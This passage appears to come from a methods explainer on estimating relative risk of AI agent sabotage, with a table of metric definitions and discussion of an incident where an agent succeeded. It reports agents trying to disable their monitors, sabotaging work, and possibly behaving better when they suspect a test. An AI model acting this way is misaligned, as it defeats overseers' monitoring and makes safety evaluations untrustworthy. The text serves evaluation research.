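| Failed attempts also count | 240 in 100,000 runs | 48 in 100,000 runs | 5 | 80% |
| At least one case in 1,000 runs | 80% | 7.7% | 10 | 90% |

The main definition fits the incident, in which the agent succeeded. A security team that wants to know how often the agent tries to disable its monitors would need the version with an RR of 5. A customer who wants to know how much the change altered the chance of encountering any sabotage would need the workload version. Missed cases do not cancel out of that version's RR, because the probability of encountering sabotage does not rise in proportion to the number of cases. Correcting for the fifth of cases that were missed lowers the RR from 10 to 9.

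The analyst should also report how often each version mentioned that it might be in a test. Suppose the version with the training change did so in 30% of runs and the other in 5%. If suspicion makes the agent behave better, the tests will have missed more sabotage by the changed version than by the other, and the RR in real use will probably be above 20.
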